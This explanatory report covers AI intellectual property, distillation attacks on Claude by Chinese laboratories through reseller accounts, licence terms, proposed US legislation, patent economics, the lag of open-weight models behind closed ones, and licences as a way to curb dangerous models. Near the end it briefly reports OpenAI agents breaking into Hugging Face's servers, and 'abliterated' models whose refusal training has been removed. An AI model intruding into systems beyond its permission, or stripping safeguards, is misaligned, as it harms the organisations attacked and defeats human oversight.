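Google does not appear to have sued anyone over these patents. Tangermann reports in *Stealing from Thieves* that Google has complained about "distillation attacks" on its Gemini model. However, the granted claims would be of little use against outsiders who train only on Gemini's text output.

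### Clauses against training rival models

Developers of closed models usually rely on their terms of use, which forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Meta dropped a similar ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but it added a requirement that any published model trained on Llama's outputs have a name beginning with "Llama". The MIT licence for DeepSeek's models has no restriction of this kind.

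Other licences allow distillation but try to apply their terms to the resulting model. The OpenRAIL licence for Stable Diffusion 2 treats a model trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly as a "derivative", which makes it subject to the same list of forbidden uses. Google's terms for its Gemma models have nearly the same definition. These definitions do not make the new model a derivative work under copyright law.

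Henderson and Lemley describe an easy way around these clauses. A customer posts a model's answers online, as people do every day, and a competitor that never agreed to the terms collects the answers and trains on them. A court might also refuse to enforce a ban on competition. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a software company's copyright because its standard licence forbade customers to develop rival software for 99 years. The Llama ban was milder because people could still build rivals without using Llama, so a court following *Lasercomb* might still have enforced it.

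American and Chinese developers train on each other's models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, among other models, to produce early training data for its Inkling model. According to Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, Elon Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. The two cases are legally quite different because Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2.5 under a broad licence, while OpenAI had published no comparable licence for its leading models.

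### The accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using its Claude models to improve their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the developers had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
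| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and says the laboratories bought access from resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. DeepSeek allegedly prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would make good training text, and to score answers for reinforcement learning. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

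Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff. Outsiders cannot check most of this, and the figures don't show how many of the answers were used in training or how much they helped. But the totals are large enough to matter. DeepSeek trained its R1 student models on about 800,000 examples, and MiniMax's alleged exchanges total about sixteen times that.

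The three companies do not appear to have published a detailed reply. In its account of V4's training data, published two months later, DeepSeek neither admits nor clearly rules out using Claude. Tom's Hardware reports that China's government rejected American claims about distillation and promised "countermeasures" if Washington used those claims to hold back Chinese developers.

*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported a White House official's accusation in July over Kimi K3. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China went further, attributing much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models.

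### Which legal claims would fit

In its statement, Anthropic mentions breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It does not allege copyright or patent infringement or announce a lawsuit. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) explains that the legal risk of distillation depends on how the distiller gained access to the teacher model and which contracts or statutes limited that access.

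A contract claim would be simplest against whoever opened the accounts. But the account holders may have been resellers, and Anthropic would have to connect them to the laboratories and then collect damages in China.

Trade secret law forbids obtaining secrets by misrepresentation, and using false accounts might well qualify. Whether the answers Claude gives to any paying customer contain a secret is a harder question. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy much of an insurance database could be unlawful even though anyone could look up a single quote. But Compulife's database already existed as a compilation, while Claude writes its answers only when someone asks.

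The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act offers another possible claim. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. Laboratories that opened new accounts after Anthropic closed their old ones would be in a similar position. But the Center for Data Innovation (2026) thinks this statute and trade secret law are probably not enough to stop state-backed extraction on an industrial scale.

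Neither would help a developer much against someone who distils its released model on their own machines.

### What Congress has proposed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* is the main bill on distillation. Its sponsor introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow it to sanction them. The White House issued a memorandum on the same problem the day after the vote.

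The bill protects only closed models, which Legisletter's *H.R. 8283* describes as those whose weights are private and whose owners control access through an app or programming interface. The bill defines an attack as querying such a model to copy it or train a competitor while evading the owner's access controls. Distilling a released model would not count as an attack, even if the developer's licence forbade it.

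Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December. Hansen (2026) was still urging it to do so in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A second bill, introduced on 22 October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and publish voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

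Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, bringing them closer to becoming law. The bills deal with hardware, but Anthropic argues that restricting exports would also limit distillation on this scale because it needs advanced chips too.

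## Whether exclusive rights slow or speed the spread of capability

Exclusive rights slow the spread of capability by restricting what people may do with a published model or method. They also influence what developers publish, which can slow or speed the spread. The restrictions probably slow the spread of AI very little now, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, while patents and lawsuits take years. The influence on what developers publish might matter more, but there is little direct evidence about it.

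If a developer will publish its weights only when large hosting companies have to pay, an enforceable right may keep some of those companies from hosting the model, but without it the developer would not publish the weights at all. Moonshot AI may have reasoned this way when it required large hosts of Kimi K3 to reach an agreement with it. However, it had been willing to release earlier models on looser terms, without that protection.

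### Bostrom's analysis of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; journal version 2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined what happens when AI developers share more of their work. He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code and promptly publishing algorithms and scientific ideas.

Bostrom expected openness to spread existing techniques faster in the short term, because one person's use of an algorithm doesn't leave less of it for others. He thought the effect would be small, since much AI research was already public. Releasing weights probably has a larger effect, because someone who downloads DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a trained model, while someone who reads a paper still has to pay for a training run.

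Over a longer period, openness could reduce investment in research, because a company that cannot exclude imitators earns less from its ideas. Bostrom listed several reasons companies might invest anyway. Research keeps their staff able to understand other people's discoveries. Copying takes time, so the inventor has a head start. The inventor may also sell something that becomes more valuable as the idea spreads, such as technical support. Good researchers also like to publish, which Bostrom noted is a reason for a company to give up secrecy but not necessarily patents.

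He also guessed that one developer's decision to be more open would speed up progress, but he found the effect of a rule for every developer ambiguous, because it could reduce the rewards for research throughout the industry. A court ruling that copyright doesn't cover weights would be closer to a general rule, because it would also apply to developers that wanted to restrict their models.

Bostrom's main worry was the race to build very advanced AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. He imagined a leading developer that needs six more months to make its finished system safe. In a tight race, it would lose its lead by waiting, and a less careful rival could go ahead.

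Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI, and it lets outsiders work on safety. Bostrom tentatively concluded that sharing safety techniques is good but that sharing code and science could increase the long-term danger. He added that openness may do less harm early on, since the information would probably have spread before the critical stage anyway.

On this analysis, a right that slows the spread of capability could be useful even if it harms the economy, but only if it slows developers near the frontier and not just their customers.

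### Strong patents and weak copyright

Strong patents could make it safer for a developer to publish its methods, because rivals would need permission to use them. This works better for architectures than for training methods, which rivals can use in secret.

Strong patents also expose a developer to infringement claims from other patent holders, and anything the developer publishes can become evidence, as MVision's blog post did. Holding its own patents as a defense deters only some of these lawsuits, so it is unclear whether stronger patents would lead developers to publish more.

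Weak copyright could discourage releases by letting anyone host a model without paying its developer. But many developers don't seem to mind, since most of the popular models that Chae and colleagues examined had permissive licences, which give up most of the protection copyright could offer. Weak copyright matters more to companies like Meta and Moonshot AI, which publish weights but try to keep some control.

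If those companies stopped publishing, the loss could outweigh the gain from removing their licence restrictions. For example, if a licence excludes a fifth of the people who would otherwise use a model, removing the restriction would increase the number of users by a quarter. That gain would disappear if developers responded by publishing a fifth fewer similar models.

Funding shortages could make this trade-off more important. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of the year, and that the effects would show in their models three to nine months later. If that happens, these laboratories will have more to gain from charging hosting companies, and a developer that can't charge them might keep its best weights private.

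Other companies have reasons to support open weights regardless of copyright law. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. NVIDIA sells the chips that run these models, and Google and Microsoft rent out computing. They can profit from a model's spread without owning rights in it, which is Bostrom's point about selling something complementary.

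### Why a patent can help or hinder later work

Economists have studied how exclusive rights affect later work in other technologies. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) begins with a simple model in which these rights could either help or hinder later work.

In their model, a company owns a basic technology, and two others could each spend $S$ to develop the same improvement, worth $\lambda$ to whoever patents it. If both try, each has an even chance of winning, and the expected reward of $\lambda/2$ doesn't cover the cost. Without a patent on the basic technology, each therefore hesitates. In equilibrium, each invests with probability $p = 2(\lambda - S)/\lambda$, so the probability that at least one does is

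$$1 - (1-p)^2 = 1 - \left(\frac{2S-\lambda}{\lambda}\right)^2$$

Suppose an improvement costs 6 to develop and is worth either 10 or 7. The probability that somebody develops it is 0.96 if it is worth 10 and about 0.49 if it is worth 7.

With a patent, the owner licenses only one developer, which removes the risk of duplication. But the owner doesn't know what the improvement is worth. It can charge 1, which the developer will always accept, or 4, which the developer will accept only if the improvement is worth 10. If the owner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the improvement is worth 10, it charges 1 and the improvement goes ahead. Without the patent, the probability of an improvement would have been about 58 per cent. If the owner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the improvement is worth 10, it charges 4, and the patent reduces the probability of an improvement from about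 72 per cent to 50 per cent.

In this model, patents do the most harm when the owner is very unsure what its technology is worth to others. Such uncertainty seems likely with a general-purpose AI method, which one company may use for chatbots and another for drug design. With a standard licence, the owner doesn't have to guess what the method is worth to each user. Apache 2.0 licenses the patents it covers for free, and members of the Shared AI License Foundation pay the same fee whatever they build.

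### Evidence from invalidated patents

The effect of exclusive rights is hard to test by comparing patented and unpatented inventions, because valuable inventions attract both patents and later research. Galasso and Schankerman avoided this problem by using the random assignment of judges at the Federal Circuit. A computer picks three judges for each patent appeal, and some judges are much more likely than others to find a patent invalid. The share of a judge's votes that were for invalidity ranged from 24.4 per cent to 76.2 per cent.

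If the three judges on a panel vote for invalidity with probabilities $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the probability of a majority is

$$f_1f_2f_3 + f_1f_2(1-f_3) + f_1(1-f_2)f_3 + (1-f_1)f_2f_3$$

Galasso and Schankerman compared patents that were more or less likely to be invalidated because of which judges happened to hear the case. They calculated how often each judge voted for invalidity from that judge's other cases. Deciding by majority vote, three judges who each vote for invalidity 30 per cent of the time would invalidate about 22 per cent of patents, while three who do so 60 per cent of the time would invalidate about 65 per cent.

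"Patents and Cumulative Innovation" examined 1,357 court decisions on patent validity from 1983 to 2008 and counted how often other companies' patents cited each disputed patent in the five years after the decision. Applicants have to cite relevant earlier patents even if a court has invalidated them. On average, invalidation increased citations by about 50 per cent. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that it came from new research rather than publicity about the case.

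Most patents showed no clear effect. The increase in citations was concentrated in computers and communications, electronics and medical instruments, with none in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. It occurred only for patents owned by large companies, and the extra citations came from small companies.

AI resembles the fields where patents did the most harm, because large companies own many of the patents and small ones do a lot of the later work. But the 50 per cent figure is probably too high for an ordinary AI patent, because only unusually valuable patents reach the Federal Circuit. The patents in those cases were also about ten years old on average when the court decided, and an AI technique may be obsolete by that age. Patents also block later work only if people respect them, and developers have built on the transformer for years without apparent interference from Google's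 patent.

The study also leaves out the effect of patents on publication. As Galasso and Schankerman point out, cancelling a patent on an existing invention is different from never offering one, because the inventor has already done the research and disclosed it.

### Evidence from gene sequences

Two studies of the human genome reached different results, apparently because they examined different kinds of rights. Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied genes that the company Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera held rights over them for up to two years, until the public project resequenced them and they entered the public domain. Williams found that the rights reduced later research and product development. Galasso and Schankerman put the reduction at about 20 to 40 per cent, taking her results together with a similar study of biomedical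 papers.

Celera relied mainly on contracts. Academics could use its data if they agreed not to pass it on, and companies had to negotiate a commercial licence. These contracts were rather like a restrictive model licence, since both are used to control information that is expensive to produce and hard to protect by copyright. Kimi K3's terms for large hosting companies are the closest comparison. Most open-weight licences allow copying and redistribution, so they should do less harm than Celera's terms did.

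In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications to later research and investment. Patented genes had been more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would have been misleading. They therefore used two methods to separate the patent's effect from the gene's value, one of which relied on differences in how lenient patent examiners were. Both methods suggested that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later work.

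One possible explanation is that a patent application publishes the sequence, while Celera's terms limited its circulation. If so, keeping weights secret would slow later research much more than patenting and publishing a method. The comparison is imperfect because a biologist could often study a patented gene without the owner noticing or objecting, whereas a company that openly sells a service based on a patented architecture is easier to find.

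### Evidence from Bell's patents and wartime books

In January 1956, the American telephone monopoly Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its 7,820 existing patents without royalties. Martin Watzinger and colleagues compared later citations to these patents with citations to similar patents from other companies. In a working paper, they estimated that the settlement increased later innovation by 17 per cent in the first five years, mainly among young and small companies.

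The increase occurred only outside telephone equipment. Bell still controlled the telephone network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so rival manufacturers had nobody to sell to and free patents were of little use to them. AI may have a similar bottleneck in computing power. Free rights to Kimi K3 help a start-up that wants to adapt the model, but the start-up would still need chips to train a successor.

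The closest historical counterpart to weak copyright in weights is a Second World War programme in which the United States government let American publishers reprint German-owned science books without the owners' permission. Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser compared these books with Swiss ones that the programme didn't cover. They found in a 2018 working paper that each 10 per cent fall in price was associated with a 43 per cent increase in citations. The cheaper books reached less wealthy libraries, and scientists near those libraries used them in new research.

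A permissive licence helps to keep the price of using a model low, because any company can host the model and undercut its developer, although users still have to pay for computing. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute compared advertised prices. One long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though the cheaper model got less far in the test.

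The books had already been written, and their German authors could hardly have expected an American wartime programme. Like the study of invalidated patents, this study measures the effects of freer use of existing work, not whether authors will produce as much in future. Williams (2017), in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, asks separately how disclosure affects research, how strong patents affect investment in new technologies, and how existing patents affect later work. The historical studies mostly address the third question, but a developer deciding whether to publish its weights is also concerned with the second.

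### The lag between closed and open models

Epoch AI estimated that, from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The lag would be six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the earlier model's.

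The real lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models to themselves.

AISI measured open models' lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from February on 70 short tasks, and as well as a model from November 2025 on simulated attacks with many steps. CAISI, the United States government's centre for testing AI, still found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in this area than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

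Smaller models spread capability further. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads, up from 650 million the previous December. Those totals include repeated and automated downloads, so the number of users must be much smaller. They still give some idea of how many copies a court would have to deal with.

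Published methods can spread within months. Hugging Face released a program that used continuous batching about seven months after the ORCA paper described the idea. The Muon optimizer appeared in late 2024, and Moonshot AI reported using it to train a larger model in February 2025. But both are successful techniques, and most published methods probably never spread.

### Comparing the lag with patents and lawsuits

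Legal processes take much longer than open models have recently taken to catch up.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Average lag of open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months |
| FriendliAI's lawsuit against Hugging Face, from filing to settlement | 17 months |
| Patent application, from first filing to publication | Usually 18 months |
| Google's first transformer patent, from first application to grant | 29 months |
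| Patent term | Usually 20 years from filing |

A patent lasts about sixty times as long as open models' average lag. If a patent takes as long to be granted as Google's first transformer patent did, seven such lags could pass before the developer gets it, and the developer normally can't sue for infringement until then. FriendliAI already had its patent when it sued Hugging Face, and 17 months later no court had decided whether Hugging Face infringed it.

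A patent on a minor improvement to training may be worthless by the time it is enforceable, but a basic architecture can stay useful long enough for a patent on it to affect several generations of models. The transformer, for example, is nearly a decade old and still widely used.

Owners can ask a court for a preliminary injunction, which stops the alleged infringement while the case continues. A judge may grant one within weeks or months, but the owner has to show that it will probably win. That would be hard for a developer whose case depends on copyright in weights, because no American court appears to have recognised such a copyright.

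Developers have hardly tried to enforce exclusive rights against users of open models, so the four-month lag doesn't show that these rights have no effect. The lag might be longer if patent owners regularly sued open-weight developers. It might also be longer if developers had decided that publication was too risky, though the cause would then be harder to see.

### Using intellectual property to restrain dangerous models

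Some policymakers have considered using licences to control dangerous models. Henderson and Lemley quote a July 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which suggested that an agency could review and approve licences before developers release weights. The developer could then sue people who used the model for prohibited purposes, and courts could order them to stop.

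Enforcement could work against large companies and hosting sites, which have known addresses, assets to lose and lawyers who will advise them to obey a court order. GitHub removed a download script after only a notice from Meta. The spread of the largest models also depends on hosting companies, because few people have the hardware to run a model the size of Kimi K3. An injunction against the main hosts would leave the file in circulation but make the model much less convenient to use.

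Even a brief delay might be useful. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to find weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers have similar tools. If the lag is four months, a further two months would give defenders 50% more time.

Licence terms can also influence people without a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley expect some companies to comply even if they might win in court, because litigation would be expensive. A developer can forbid some things that the First Amendment bars the American government from banning, such as certain kinds of hate speech.

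Exclusive rights are harder to enforce against the people most likely to misuse a model. Someone who runs it at home has no hosting company to report or block them, and the developer may never learn about the misuse. A determined user can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 listings on Hugging Face under "abliterated", a term for models with this training removed. A court could order Hugging Face to delete these models, but people who had already downloaded them would still have their copies.

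Many of the leading open-weight models come from China. An American court can order an American host to remove GLM-5.3, but it can't easily make the model's Chinese developer, Z.ai, stop publishing the weights, and nobody can recall the copies that already exist. Any copyright in the weights would belong to Z.ai, not the United States government. An American patent might cover the model's architecture, but it wouldn't apply to people running the model in China.

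A bigger problem is that the rights belong to the company that chose to publish the model, which has no general duty to sue and may not want to. Henderson and Lemley think companies are more likely to enforce terms that restrict competitors than terms that prohibit harmful uses. They add that AI developers may avoid contract lawsuits altogether, since many collected training data from websites whose terms forbade it. A ruling that such terms are enforceable could be used against them.

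A patent owner that wanted to restrain dangerous AI could sue even people who had never accepted a licence, and could refuse permission to developers it considered reckless. But it would need a valid patent on something those developers couldn't avoid using, and it would have to persuade a judge to stop the infringement and not just award a royalty. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), American courts consider whether money would be enough compensation, how an injunction would affect both sides, and whether it would harm the public interest. The danger of the model might help the owner on the public interest, but a company that licenses the same patent to others would have trouble showing that money wasn't enough.

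Restrictions could also hurt people trying to prevent harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked the work, according to CBS News. Henderson and Lemley cite Llama 3.2, whose licence forbids users to bypass the model's safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research. Those terms may deter a university from testing the model but are unlikely to deter a criminal.

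Open models have defensive value, but a particular release may still be unsafe. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with the companies that signed the July letter and thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as to make them easier. Neither copyright nor patent law requires courts to weigh these risks when deciding who owns a model.

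### Statutes instead of private terms

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators and courts decide which uses of AI are unlawful. Developers can write terms that protect their business, whereas legislation goes through a public political process. Many of the worst uses, such as making sexual images of children, are already crimes in many countries. Henderson and Lemley want the law to cover others, including sexual images of adults made without their consent, but they oppose banning open models.

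They are also sceptical of statutes that depend on licences, such as California's AI Transparency Act. They argue that users will have little reason to keep the hidden labels the Act requires if nobody enforces the licences.

Legislation can't recall published weights either, and police may struggle to identify an anonymous user or arrest one abroad. But a statute against a harmful use can apply to people who never accepted a licence, and a prosecutor doesn't need the developer's cooperation to bring a case. If someone in California uses GLM-5.3 to break into a company's network, they can face charges for the break-in regardless of who owns the rights in the model or where they downloaded it.
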